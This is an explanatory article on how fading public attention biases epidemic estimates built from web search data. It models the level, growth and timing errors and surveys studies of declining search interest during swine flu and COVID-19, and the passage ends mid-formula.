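# How fading public attention distorts epidemic forecasts based on web searches, and whether the distortion can be modelled

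## How search counts are turned into estimates of infection

Search-based disease surveillance estimates how much illness there is in a population from what people type into search engines. People with a fever or a lost sense of smell often look up the symptom before seeing a doctor, and many people with a mild illness never see one. When an epidemic grows, searches for its symptoms usually grow too. Google applied the idea to influenza in 2008, and researchers in many countries later applied it to COVID-19.

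The number of searches depends on how many people are ill and how likely they are to search, and that likelihood changes over time. When a disease is new and fills the news, people look up even a mild cough. A year later they know what the cough may mean, and fewer of them search. The same number of searches can then mean many more infections, so an estimate that ignores the change will be too low.

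### Why searches arrive before official figures

In the 2022 Health Information National Trends Survey in the United States, 85% of respondents who use the internet had looked for health information online in the past year. Some people do this to decide whether their symptoms are serious enough to see a doctor, so they search before any visit.

Official figures are delayed because records have to be gathered after patients seek care. For influenza, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) relies on selected doctors who report how many of their patients have flu-like illness. Collecting, combining and publishing those reports takes about two weeks, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*. Hospital figures are quicker. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang,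 2025) reports that the CDC releases flu admissions weekly with a one-week delay, while Google publishes search data in near real time.

Researchers can fill that gap with a nowcast, an estimate of the present level of disease made before the official figures arrive. A forecast estimates the level at a future date. Both require researchers to calibrate search counts against a reference series, such as reported cases, hospital admissions or survey results.

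Searches have a lead time if they rise and fall some days before the reference series, and the size of the lead depends heavily on which series is used. The literature review in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) reports that searches and other digital indicators in England ran ahead of hospital admissions by roughly 5 to 20 days in many places, though the lead varied between waves and regions. However, *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) compared searches with a household survey of 111,752 people in England in the winter of 2023/24 and found that searches trailed the onset of symptoms by 3 to 12 days, depending on the symptom. Part of that delay may come from the study's estimates of how long symptoms last, which look too long for fever, so searches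 probably trail illness by only a little.

Asplin and colleagues had to estimate durations because surveys usually measure prevalence, while epidemic models use incidence. Prevalence is the share of people who are infected, or have a symptom, at a given time. Incidence is the number of new infections or symptom onsets per day or week. If 1,000 people a day develop a cough and each cough lasts ten days, 10,000 people are coughing on any given day. Prevalence also peaks later than incidence, because people who fell ill before the peak are still coughing after it. Researchers use the length of the illness to convert prevalence to incidence. Asplin and colleagues use searches as a stand-in for incidence by assuming that people search when a symptom begins, which is a simplification because some wait several days.

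### What a search figure measures

Google does not publish the number of searches for a term. On Google Trends, its public website for search statistics, it takes a sample of searches, divides those for the chosen term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 100. It also removes repeat searches by one person within a short time. The result is relative search volume: searches for a term as a share of all searches, usually rescaled so that the highest value is 100. With *n* for the searches for the term in a given week and *N* for all searches that week,

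relative search volume = 100 × (*n* / *N*) ÷ (the largest *n* / *N* in the period requested).

An invented city shows what this does.

| Week | Searches for "loss of smell" | All searches | Share | Value if weeks 1–4 are requested | Value if only weeks 3–4 are requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 10 | – |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.50% | 100 | – |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 20 | 100 |
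| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.05% | 10 | 50 |

Between weeks 3 and 4 the number of searches for the symptom stays the same, but the value halves because people search twice as much for everything else. Google's trainers warn journalists in the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* lesson that a falling line means a falling share of searches, and not necessarily fewer searches. The other problem appears in the last two columns, where week 3 scores 20 in one download and 100 in another, though nothing about that week has changed.

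Now suppose the period includes the first wave of COVID-19, when sick and healthy people alike were searching. If the share peaked at 1% in that wave, a later wave that reaches 0.02% appears as a 2, and one that reaches 0.004% appears as 0 because Google rounds 0.4 down to a whole number. West (2020) demonstrated this effect in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*: when he requested the small Bavarian town of Arnstorf together with Munich, Arnstorf's line was zero for the whole of 2019. Rounding also affects searches for one symptom over several years. An 80 on the chart is accurate to about 1%, but a 2 can stand for anything between 1.5 and 2.5, so if two later waves both show a 2, one may be up to two-thirds larger than the other.

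Rescaling preserves the proportions between values, apart from rounding, so if every value shrinks fiftyfold, a model can multiply by fifty. But rounding makes small waves less precise. A new record peak also changes every earlier value in the next download, so a conversion fitted to the old download no longer works.

Other faults in the data can make slow changes in public behaviour harder to detect. Google shows 0 whenever searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold, so a zero means only that there were few searches. It also draws a fresh sample each day, so the same request gives slightly different figures from day to day, and the differences are largest for rare terms and small places. Google changed how it collects the data in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and volumes were higher after the January 2022 change. Djorno and colleagues saw the number of zeros in their flu terms jump by 40%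 at the start of 2024, possibly after another such change. A sudden jump like that during an epidemic is easy to mistake for a change in public interest.

These faults can spoil a forecast. When Djorno and colleagues used untreated search data to predict US flu admissions, the predictions were worse than those made without search data. After they grouped similar terms, smoothed the noise and removed long-term trends, the search data improved accuracy by 58% nationally.

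### Stitching a long series together

A study of several waves needs daily values over several years, but Google may return weekly figures for a request that long. Researchers therefore request shorter, overlapping periods and use the overlaps to put all the values on one scale.

Velichko and Mahmoud built daily US and worldwide series from September 2019 to December 2024 in this way. They requested blocks of 250 days, each of which shared 45 days with the block before. For every shared day they divided the older block's value by the newer block's value, discarded the extreme ratios and took the median. They calculated the median on logarithms, so that a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ count as equally far from 1:

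*s* = exp( median of log( *x*<sub>old</sub> / *x*<sub>new</sub> ) ).

They then multiplied the newer block by *s*, averaged the two blocks' values on the shared days, and moved on to the next block. If the values for the shared days are 8, 10 and 12 in the old block and 40, 50 and 60 in the new one, *s* is 0.2, and every value in the new block is reduced to a fifth. Once the chain was complete, they rescaled it so that its highest value was 100 again.

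An error in one join affects every block after it. Covering those five years takes about nine joins, and if each is off by 5% in the same direction, the last block is off by 55%. Errors normally cancel to some extent. They are largest where the overlap falls in a quiet period, because the values there are small and rounding distorts them more. If these errors make the stitched series drift slowly downwards, the drift looks just like fading public interest.

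In July 2025 Google announced a programming interface for Trends that keeps one scale across requests, so that users can join separate downloads directly (Google, 2025). It covers only the most recent 1,800 days, up to two days ago, so by late 2026 it no longer included the first waves of COVID-19. As of August 2026 the interface was still in testing, and Google was taking applications from test users.

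### The symptom search dataset

Much of the COVID-19 research uses a separate product, the COVID-19 Search Trends symptoms dataset, which Google released in September 2020. It covers more than 400 symptoms, signs and conditions and gives a time series for each region. Google assigns searches to these categories itself, so researchers don't have to choose search terms. For example, a search for "acid reflux and coughing up mucus" counts towards cough, heartburn and gastroesophageal reflux disease.

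Google's *COVID-19 Search Trends symptoms dataset* (2021) documentation describes a calculation that differs from that of Google Trends in two ways. First, Google divides by the number of people who used its search engine in the region that day, rather than by the number of searches. The result is roughly the probability that a user there looks up the symptom that day. Second, Google sets the highest value for any symptom in the region to 100 and keeps the same multiplier for later releases, so a later wave can score above 100 and the old values don't change. Because each region has its own multiplier, values for cough and fever are comparable within a region, but values for cough are not comparable between regions.

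This makes the dataset better suited than the Trends website to following a symptom over several years, but it also has breaks. Google adds random noise to protect privacy, and it adopted a new multiplier for the US weekly data in December 2020. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which republished the data for forecasters, recorded a fault at Google that lowered every value by 25% to 50% between 13 May and 6 August 2024, and nobody could recover the lost data.

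In 2021 Google promised to keep updating the dataset for as long as public health experts found it useful, but the updates appear to have ended. Delphi's *Google Symptoms* page lists the feed as inactive, with no new data after 16 November 2025. Delphi does not give a reason, so this is good but indirect evidence that Google has stopped. Either way, the dataset is now mainly useful for studying past waves.

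### The simplest conversion: Google Flu Trends

Estimating disease from searches requires a formula that links the two. The best-known early one came from Google Flu Trends, a service launched in November 2008 to estimate flu activity in the United States. Google's team took the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2008 and divided each one's weekly count by the total for all searches in the same place. The team then tested each search separately for how closely it followed the CDC's figures for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness in nine regions. It added together the 45 searches that matched best to get the flu-related share of all searches.

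The team linked the two shares with a straight line, after converting both to log-odds. The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that. With *I* for the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness and *Q* for the share of searches that are flu-related, the model is

logit(*I*) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × logit(*Q*) + error.

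The constants β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> come from fitting the line to past data. Using log-odds keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. When the shares of searches and doctor visits are both small and β<sub>1</sub> is close to 1, the estimated share of visits is roughly proportional to the share of searches. With illustrative values of β<sub>0</sub> = 4 and β<sub>1</sub> = 1, the formula estimates that 5.2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness if 0.1% of searches are flu-related, and 9.9% if 0.2% are.

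The team calibrated the line on data up to March 2007 and tested it on 42 later weeks of held-back data. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across the regions, and they were available one to two weeks before the CDC's reports. But among 50 million candidate searches, some will follow the flu by accident. "High school basketball", which is played in winter, made the top 100, though not the final 45. The test also covered only an ordinary flu season, much like those used for calibration.

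The formula's weak point is the assumption that β<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>1</sub> keep their old values in a new season. This requires that people with flu-like symptoms search and go to the doctor as often as before, and that healthy people's curiosity about flu has not changed much. The reference series here is doctor visits, so estimating infections also requires assuming that a steady share of infected people seek care. Google's team foresaw that in a pandemic, worried healthy people might search in large numbers and push the estimate too high. If ill people stop searching, the estimate will be too low.

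Google Flu Trends later made large errors, and Google closed it in 2015. The link between illness and searching is still changing, and AI chatbots are a new cause. Xu, Du and Gardner (2026), in *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations*, find that as chatbot use rises, Google searches for symptoms become less useful for predicting hospital admissions.

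## What happens to the estimate when people search less

A formula like the one behind Google Flu Trends works only while each search stands for the same amount of illness. To see how that breaks down, it helps to split the searches for a symptom on day *t* by the reason people made them:

*S*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) + *p*(*t*) × *I*(*t*).

*S*(*t*) is the total number of searches on day *t*. Background searches, *b*(*t*), are searches people would make without any epidemic, for example because of an ordinary cold. News-driven searches, *m*(*t*), come from people who are not ill but have read about the outbreak or worry about it. *I*(*t*) is the number of people who develop the symptom that day because of the epidemic, and *p*(*t*) is the search propensity, the probability that such a person looks up the symptom. If 10,000 people fall ill and *p* is 0.20, they make 2,000 searches.

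The equation assumes that ill people search once, on the day their symptoms begin. It also uses the number of searches, while Google publishes only a rescaled share of all searches. If the total number of Google searches is steady, the rescaling multiplies the counts by a constant and the argument stays the same.

In *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017) use a similar equation, in which each count is the sum of a signal from infections, systematic noise and random noise. They call a change in the number of searches per infection (*p* in the equation above) "encoding drift" and a change in the systematic noise (*b* or *m*) "sample bias drift". Attention decay can involve both.

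### How large the terms are

Nobody records *p* from day to day, but several studies suggest its size. Hochberg, Allon and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Assessment of the Frequency of Online Searches for Symptoms Before Diagnosis*, found 12,367 Bing users who had typed something like "I have gout", then checked whether they had searched for the symptoms earlier. On average, 15.5% had. The share ranged from 1.8% for cellulitis, a skin infection, to 30.8% for angina or coronary heart disease. It was 23% for mononucleosis, which like flu causes a sore throat and tiredness, though only 91 people had that diagnosis.

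Surveys give higher figures. The systematic review *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* estimates that about 35% of the general population uses the web to assess symptoms, with a range of 25% to 75% between groups. *What Did You Google?* cites estimates that 15.1% to 47% of emergency patients with internet access searched before their visit. People who sometimes look up symptoms don't do so every time they are ill, so the population figure probably overstates *p* for any one illness. A propensity of 0.20 is therefore plausible for a new disease, but it is not a measured value for COVID-19.

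Background searches can be as numerous as searches by the ill. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, recorded the web browsing of a US panel during the 2014/15 flu season and asked 654 of its members about their symptoms. People from households with fever and cough were 1.57 times as likely as others to make a flu-type search (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.34). On that estimate, members of affected households would have made about two thirds of their flu-type searches anyway. Trained coders had already removed news-related searches such as "Obama sore throat", so news explains little of this background. For a rare disease, nearly all the traffic can be background. Priedhorsky and colleagues note that readers requested Wikipedia's English article on rabies 1.6 million times in 2013, when the United States had two cases.

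### Why the terms shrink

Familiarity is the most obvious reason for a fall in *p*. People who already know that a lost sense of smell points to COVID-19, or who have had the disease before, have little reason to look it up. Hochberg and colleagues tested the general idea by asking people which symptoms belong to which condition. The better people recognised a condition's symptoms, the less often patients had searched for them (rank correlation −0.47 across 14 conditions). With so few conditions, the correlation could be due to chance (*P* = 0.08). It also compares different diseases, while attention decay concerns one disease over time.

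In the same data, patients also searched 14% more often for conditions with more alarming symptoms, so *p* may fall if a disease becomes milder or if people come to see it as milder.

Less news lowers *m* directly. It probably lowers *p* as well, because news coverage teaches ill people that their symptom may matter. Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, found that in Italy searches for taste and smell loss began to rise before the first news reports linked the symptoms to COVID-19 on 16 March 2020, so ill people were probably searching unprompted. In the United States the outbreak came later, and searches for smell loss peaked together with the news coverage. From March to August, the correlation between smell-loss searches and news was 0.50 in the United States and 0.17 in Italy. So searches for the same term can consist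 mostly of *p* × *I* in one country and include a good deal of *m* in another.

People can also turn to other sources. In Finland, readers opened the "New coronavirus" article on the public Health Library website 744,113 times in one week of March 2020. Reported cases were highest in November, but views of the article did not surge again. Mukka, Pesälä and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Citizens' and Health Care Professionals' Searches for Smell/Taste Disorders and Coronavirus*, suggest familiarity, weariness with the coverage and a move to other sources as explanations. Their counts cannot show which mattered most.

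The terms can also grow. Priedhorsky and colleagues point out that search engines suggest searches as people type, which can raise the number of searches per infection. Background searches also vary by season. *Association of Search Query Interest in Gastrointestinal Symptoms With COVID-19 Diagnosis* describes how US searches for fever, cough and diarrhoea rise every December, when colds and flu spread. A winter wave of a new disease therefore starts from a higher *b* than a summer wave.

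### The level error

Suppose an epidemic has two waves. In wave 1, 10,000 people fall ill each day and *p* is 0.20, so they make 2,000 searches. In wave 2, 30,000 fall ill each day, but *p* has dropped to 0.08, so they make 2,400. Infections have tripled, but searches have risen by only a fifth.

A forecaster who calibrates a model on wave 1 finds that five people fall ill for every search, so the model multiplies searches by a scaling factor of 5. With 2,400 searches a day in wave 2, the model estimates 2,400 × 5 = 12,000 daily cases. That is 60% below the actual 30,000, which would require a scaling factor of 12.5.

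With no background or news-driven searches, the ratio of the estimate to the truth is

estimate / true cases = *p*<sub>2</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

The size of the waves drops out. An estimate for a wave of 3,000 cases would be 60% too low as well.

News-driven searches make the error worse if they come mainly in wave 1. Suppose healthy people add 3,000 searches a day in wave 1 and none in wave 2. The forecaster now sees 5,000 searches for 10,000 cases in wave 1, so the scaling factor is 2 cases per search, and the estimate for wave 2 falls to 4,800. That is 84% too low, though the added searches don't change how ill people search. If the extra searches come in wave 2 instead, they push the estimate up.

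| News-driven searches a day | Searches in wave 1 | Scaling factor | Searches in wave 2 | Estimate for wave 2 | True cases in wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5 | 2,400 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 in wave 1 only | 5,000 | 2 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 30,000 |
| 3,600 in wave 2 only | 2,000 | 5 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The estimate in the bottom row is correct only because the fall in *p* and the burst of news cancel out. A forecaster who checked it against a good survey would conclude that the model still worked, but the estimate would drop to 12,000 once the news coverage subsided. Priedhorsky and colleagues propose measuring this risk by the share of a count that comes from noise, which they call deceptiveness. In the bottom row it is 3,600 / 6,000, or 60%. Calculating it requires knowing how many searches came from ill people, so with real data researchers can only estimate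 it.

If *b* is the same every day, a model with a constant term can subtract it, so a steady background distorts the estimate less. News-driven searches are harder to subtract because they often rise when cases rise, so the model counts them as searches caused by illness.

During the 2009 flu pandemic, searches for "flu" followed news coverage more closely than cases. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) compared weekly US figures from March 2009 to March 2010. News mentions peaked in the last week of April, while infections peaked in October and November, when both news coverage and searches for "flu" had already fallen a long way. Searches for "flu" had a correlation of 0.85 with news and 0.27 with confirmed cases. Healthy people who read the news also search for "flu" because it is the name of the disease, so *m* is likely to be larger for "flu" than for a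 symptom.

Egypt may offer an example of the level error itself. *Research of the Correlation between the H1N1 Morbidity Data and Google Trends* (2015) describes a model that estimated H1N1 flu there from searches. Search volume was high in 2009 and low in later years. The epidemic peaked again in 2011, but the model's estimates did not. The paper's explanation is that after a year people knew the symptoms and how to avoid infection, so they no longer needed to search. That fits a fall in *p*, though most of the search terms had very low volumes in Egypt, and rounding and noise could have hidden part of a real rise in searches.

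### The growth error

Forecasters often care less about the number of infections than about whether it is rising and how fast. A constant propensity to search does not distort the estimate of that growth. If one in five ill people searches throughout the epidemic, searches double whenever cases double.

If the propensity is falling, its rate of decline comes off the growth rate. Let cases grow at a rate *r* per day and let *p* fall at a rate *λ* per day. Leaving out background and news, searches are proportional to

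e<sup>*rt*</sup> × e<sup>−*λt*</sup> = e<sup>(*r* − *λ*)*t*</sup>.

If *p* falls by 1% a day while cases grow by 3% a day, searches grow by only 2% a day. Doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so cases appear to double every 35 days when they really double every 23. If cases grow by 1% a day, searches stay flat. If cases fall by 3% a day, searches fall by 4%, and cases appear to halve every 17 days when they really halve every 23. A steady fall in attention therefore makes outbreaks seem to grow more slowly and decline more quickly than they do.

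As public attention fades, the estimate can even fall while infections rise. Suppose that ill people make 2,000 searches a day, growing by 3% a day as infections rise, and healthy people make 3,000, falling by 5% a day as they lose interest in the news. The next day, ill people make 60 more searches and healthy people make 150 fewer, so total searches fall by 1.8%.

A large background has a milder effect. If half of all searches are a constant background and the number of ill people grows by 3% a day, total searches grow by 1.5%. The background makes declines look smaller too, whereas a fall in *p* lowers the estimated growth rate whether the number of ill people is rising or falling.

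The same error carries over to the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1. Hotz, Glock and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring the spread of COVID-19 by estimating reproduction numbers over time*, estimate it by dividing today's new infections by a weighted sum of earlier ones:

*R*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) / [*w*(1) × *I*(*t* − 1) + *w*(2) × *I*(*t* − 2) + …].

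The weight *w*(*τ*) is the share of transmission that happens *τ* days after infection. When searches replace infections in the formula, a constant *p* cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A falling *p* does not cancel, because today's value in the numerator is lower than the earlier values in the denominator. If *p* falls at a rate *λ* and people pass the disease on after exactly five days, the estimate equals the true *R* multiplied by e<sup>−5*λ*</sup>. When *p* falls by 1% a day, the estimate is about 5% too low, so a growing epidemic with a true *R* of 1.05 appears to have an *R* of 0.999.

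Sanguinetti (2020), in *Systematic errors in estimates of R<sub>t</sub> from symptomatic cases*, simulated the opposite case, in which the observed share of infections rises. An epidemic moves from a young population, where 30% of infected people develop symptoms, to an old one, where 80% do. During the shift, an estimate of *R* based on symptomatic cases was about 10% too high. Because the observed share nearly tripled, using symptomatic cases to compare the size of the two waves would have given an error of almost a factor of three. The error in *R* was much smaller because it depends on how fast the share changes from one day to the next.

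A slow decline in attention therefore distorts estimates of level more than estimates of growth. If *p* falls from 0.20 to 0.08 over six months, or about 0.5% a day, the estimated level ends up 60% too low, while *R* is only about 2.5% too low throughout. A sudden drop distorts *R* more. If *p* halves in the week after a big story disappears from the news, the estimate of *R* is nearly 40% too low for that week, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a lockdown.

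Sanguinetti divided each group's symptomatic cases by that group's known share with symptoms, which cut the error by a factor of seven in the simplest simulation. This correction depends on knowing the shares, so the equivalent for searches would require knowing *p* on each day.

### The timing error

Fading attention can also make searches appear to run ahead of the epidemic. Suppose that a wave is bell-shaped, with its peak on day *T* and a width *σ*:

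*I*(*t*) = *A* × exp( −(*t* − *T*)² / 2*σ*² ),

where *A* is the number of cases at the peak. Let *p* fall at the rate *λ*. The logarithm of searches is then

ln *S*(*t*) = constant − (*t* − *T*)² / 2*σ*² − *λt*.

Searches peak when the slope of this expression is zero, that is, when −(*t* − *T*) / *σ*² − *λ* = 0. The solution is

*t* = *T* − *λσ*².

With a decline of 1% a day and a *σ* of 20 days, searches peak 0.01 × 400 = 4 days before cases do. A wave with this *σ* stays above half its maximum height for about 47 days.

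Near the top of the wave, the number of cases hardly changes from day to day, so even a small daily fall in *p* is enough to turn searches downwards. The whole curve shifts, not just the peak, because multiplying a bell curve by a steady exponential decline gives another bell curve of the same width, centred *λσ*² days earlier. If a researcher rescales both curves to a maximum of 100, as Google Trends does with searches, searches are four days ahead on the way up as well as on the way down. Each day's searches depend only on that day's cases, so they contain no advance information about the next day's cases, even though the chart looks just like early warning.

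Some leads that search estimates have over official figures are real, because people search before they get tested and before laboratories report. Fading attention adds to such a lead by an amount that is difficult to determine. In *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020) combined searches for 19 symptoms in several countries, weighting each symptom by how often COVID-19 patients had it, and shifted confirmed cases back in time until the two curves matched best. After they reduced the estimated effect of news, the best match in the first wave came from a shift of 16.7 days on average across seven countries, ranging from 6 days in Australia to 31 in Canada. Without that reduction the lead was 1.7 days longer, because people in most of the countries had begun to worry before infections took off.

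Lampos and colleagues' adjustment targets news, so a steady fall in *p* could still account for some of the 16.7-day lead. If *σ* is 20 days, a fall of 1% a day would account for four days of the lead, and it would take a fall of about 4% a day to account for all of it. If *σ* is 30 days, a fall of about 2% a day would be enough. Slow testing is a likelier explanation for much of the lead. Lampos and colleagues note that some countries tested people with mild illness only if their symptoms persisted.

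Comparing waves of different widths could help show whether a lead comes from reporting delays or fading attention. By the formula, a lead caused by fading attention grows with the square of the wave's width, while one caused by reporting delays should not depend on the width. If attention faded at the same rate in both waves, a wave with a *σ* of 10 would show a lead of one day and a wave with a *σ* of 30 a lead of nine. Testing delays also change between waves, so the comparison would give a hint at best.

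News coverage can make searches peak earlier or later relative to cases. Early news of an outbreak can prompt searches long before local cases peak. In the United States in 2009, for example, news coverage of the flu peaked about two months before the first peak in cases. Velichko and Mahmoud also describe the opposite sequence, in which reported cases rise, coverage follows, and readers then look up the symptoms it mentions, so searches trail cases. The lead that searches have over cases in one wave can therefore shrink or reverse in the next, even if the disease spreads in the same way.

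### Why searches alone cannot separate attention from infection

All three errors would be easy to correct if *p* were known, but researchers cannot work it out from the searches alone. Even if they know the background and news-driven searches exactly and subtract them, they are left with the product *p* × *I*, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. The 2,400 searches a day in wave 2 fit 30,000 cases with a propensity of 0.08, 60,000 cases with 0.04, and 15,000 cases with 0.16 equally well.

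The general proof takes one line. Choose any positive number *c*(*t*) for each day, multiply the cases by it and divide the propensity by it:

[*p*(*t*) / *c*(*t*)] × [*c*(*t*) × *I*(*t*)] = *p*(*t*) × *I*(*t*).

The number of searches on each day is the same whatever values *c*(*t*) takes. The only limit is that *c*(*t*) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so 2,400 searches by ill people who each search once imply at least 2,400 cases, with no upper limit.

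Search data from more days does not help, because each day adds one known number (searches) and two unknown ones (cases and the propensity to search). Using several symptoms does not solve the problem either, because halving every propensity has the same effect on searches as halving the number of cases. If searches for cough halve while searches for loss of smell hold steady, the two propensities have changed relative to each other. If both halve, interest may have faded or there may be half as many cases.

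In the standard model, the random variation in the counts does not reveal *p*. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) shows why in a study of tuberculosis in Brazil, where the official register misses some cases. If the true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, and each case has the same chance of being in the register, then the recorded number also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the true mean multiplied by the chance of recording. The average and the scatter both depend only on that product, so high incidence with poor recording can produce the same distribution of counts as low incidence with good recording. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) contains a similar proof for problems that residents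 report to their city. Searches by ill people have the same structure, with the decision to search in place of the decision to report.

Explanatory variables are of limited help, because Stoner and colleagues found that fitting the model does not reveal whether a variable affects the true number of cases or the share that gets recorded. For example, if searches fall when news coverage falls, people may have lost interest, or coverage may have shrunk because there were fewer cases to write about. The researcher has to decide which it is before fitting the model.

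Assuming a shape for the curves may not be enough either. If a researcher assumes that the wave is bell-shaped and that *p* falls at a steady but unknown rate, the predicted searches form a perfect bell for every rate of decline, including zero, as the timing error shows. An early wave with constant attention and a later wave with fading attention therefore fit the data equally well.

Information from outside the search data helps. Stoner and colleagues say this can be either some counts that are known to be complete or a well-founded prior estimate of the average recording rate. They used a prior estimate because Brazil had no complete counts for its small regions, but studies of the register had put national detection at 84% to 91%. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from a test that estimated the rate of all diabetes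 visits using only hospital inpatient visits. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, a model with enough prior information scored 749, compared with 450 for a model given all the visits and 37,400 for one that ignored the missing visits.

For searches, the outside information could be a household survey that measures infections directly, or an assumption about how quickly interest fades. Reported cases are a weaker guide, because the share of infections that tests detect also changes over time. One good survey can determine *p* for the day it takes place. For example, if it finds 30,000 new cases and there are 2,400 searches by ill people, *p* is 0.08. But this value goes out of date. If *p* keeps falling by 1% a day, an estimate that still uses 0.08 a month later will be 26% too low.

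## How public attention falls during an outbreak

Search data show how overall interest in an outbreak changes, but not how likely ill people are to search. In most of the outbreaks researchers have followed, searches for the disease's name peaked early, fell quickly, and then stayed low for months or years, with brief rises when something new happened.

### The swine flu spike of 2009

Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Were people imitating others or exercising rational choice in on-line searches*, tracked Google searches for "swine flu" in 30 countries in April and May 2009. For each country they noted when searches first appeared, when they peaked, when they had fallen to half the peak, and how much search activity remained on 8 May. Seven of the countries show the range of results.

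| Country | First searches | Peak | Days from peak to half | Share of peak left on 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 24 April | 30 April | 1.5 | 13.0% |
| United Kingdom | 24 April | 30 April | 2 | 19.2% |
| United States | 24 April | 30 April | 1.5 | 8.2% |
| Mexico | 24 April | 28 April | 3.5 | 11.6% |
| Australia | 25 April | 28 April | 4 | 8.8% |
| Brazil | 26 April | 30 April | 2 | 39.4% |
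| India | 26 April | 2 May | 2.5 | 22.0% |

Canadian searches took six days to reach their peak and another day and a half to fall to half of it. Eight days after the peak, on 8 May, they were at 13% of it. If they had kept halving every day and a half, they would have been at 2.5%. The fall slowed, so an exponential decline, which takes off the same percentage every day, fits badly. Searches rose and fell months before US infections peaked in the autumn.

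Ten of the 30 countries, including Italy and South Korea, show 0% on 8 May, probably because searches there for the English phrase were too few to meet Google's privacy threshold.

Bentley and Ormerod also found that where searches took longer to rise from half their peak to the peak itself, they fell back to half more quickly (correlation −0.74). They concluded that people were searching for their own reasons and not copying each other. The correlation is weak support for this, because both durations depend on the day of the peak. Italian searches rose above half their peak on 26 April and dropped below it on 2 May, almost the same days as in Canada. But searches peaked on 27 April in Italy and 30 April in Canada, so Italy seems to have had a fast rise and a slow fall, and Canada the reverse. Small chance differences in the date of the peak would produce a negative correlation on their own.

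### The first months of COVID-19

In the United States, interest in COVID-19 first fell before the epidemic had properly begun. Husain, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States*, found that relative search volume for "coronavirus" declined from 1 to 21 February 2020, including in New York and Seattle, where the virus was already spreading undetected. Search volume then rose sharply between 9 and 12 March, reaching 99 out of 100. On 11 March the National Basketball Association suspended its season and the actor Tom Hanks was reported to be infected, and each story drew more than ten million searches. Searches related to "coronavirus symptoms" passed five million that day, and most must have come from people who did not have the disease.

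Local news produced smaller bursts. Bento, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses to news*, compared searches in US states before and after each state announced its first case, using data from January to mid-March 2020. Searches for "coronavirus" rose by 36% the next day (95% confidence interval 27% to 44%) and returned to the baseline within a week or two. Their model subtracts national changes on the same day, so the baseline is the level expected without the state's own announcement, and that level was rising in March. Searches for "hand sanitizer" rose by 35% and stayed high until the data ended.

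The clearest evidence that public attention can fall without a drop in news or illness comes from *Collective response to the media coverage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues, 2020). They collected 227,768 news articles and 13,448 news videos from Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada between February and mid-May 2020. They measured attention by 278 million views of Wikipedia pages related to COVID-19 and 3.8 million Reddit comments. In all four countries, attention peaked before news coverage and cases did, then dropped sharply while both stayed high.

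To measure this saturation, they predicted each day's attention from that day's news and from a "memory" of earlier news, in which older coverage counts for less:

*M*(*t*) = e<sup>−1/*τ*</sup> × news(*t* − 1) + e<sup>−2/*τ*</sup> × news(*t* − 2) + …,

attention(*t*) = *α*<sub>1</sub> × news(*t*) + *α*<sub>2</sub> × *M*(*t*) + error.

The sum goes back *τ* days, and the researchers chose *τ* by testing which value predicted best. In every country, and for both Wikipedia and Reddit, *α*<sub>1</sub> was positive and *α*<sub>2</sub> negative. In the British Wikipedia data they were 0.99 and −0.47. A day of heavy coverage therefore brought fewer readers if the days before it had also been full of COVID-19 news. The model with memory explained 73% to 90% of the variation and performed much better in every country than a model that used only case numbers.

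The results from the four countries are not independent. Wikipedia does not publish views of an English article by country, so Gozzi and colleagues divided each day's views according to each country's share of English Wikipedia traffic that month. This method gives the British, American and Canadian curves nearly the same shape. The Reddit data are separate, but Reddit's users are mostly young and male, and only 445 of the commenters were from Italy.

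In China, Cui and Kertész (2020), in *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo*, recorded the 50 most popular hashtags on the microblogging site Weibo every five minutes from December 2019 to April 2020. Of the 26,022 hashtags they collected, 9,120 concerned COVID-19. They calculated how long these stayed on the list, as a running average from the start of the outbreak. From 22 January to 18 February the average followed an exponential curve,

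average hours on the list = 4.13 × e<sup>−0.31*t*</sup> + 5.72,

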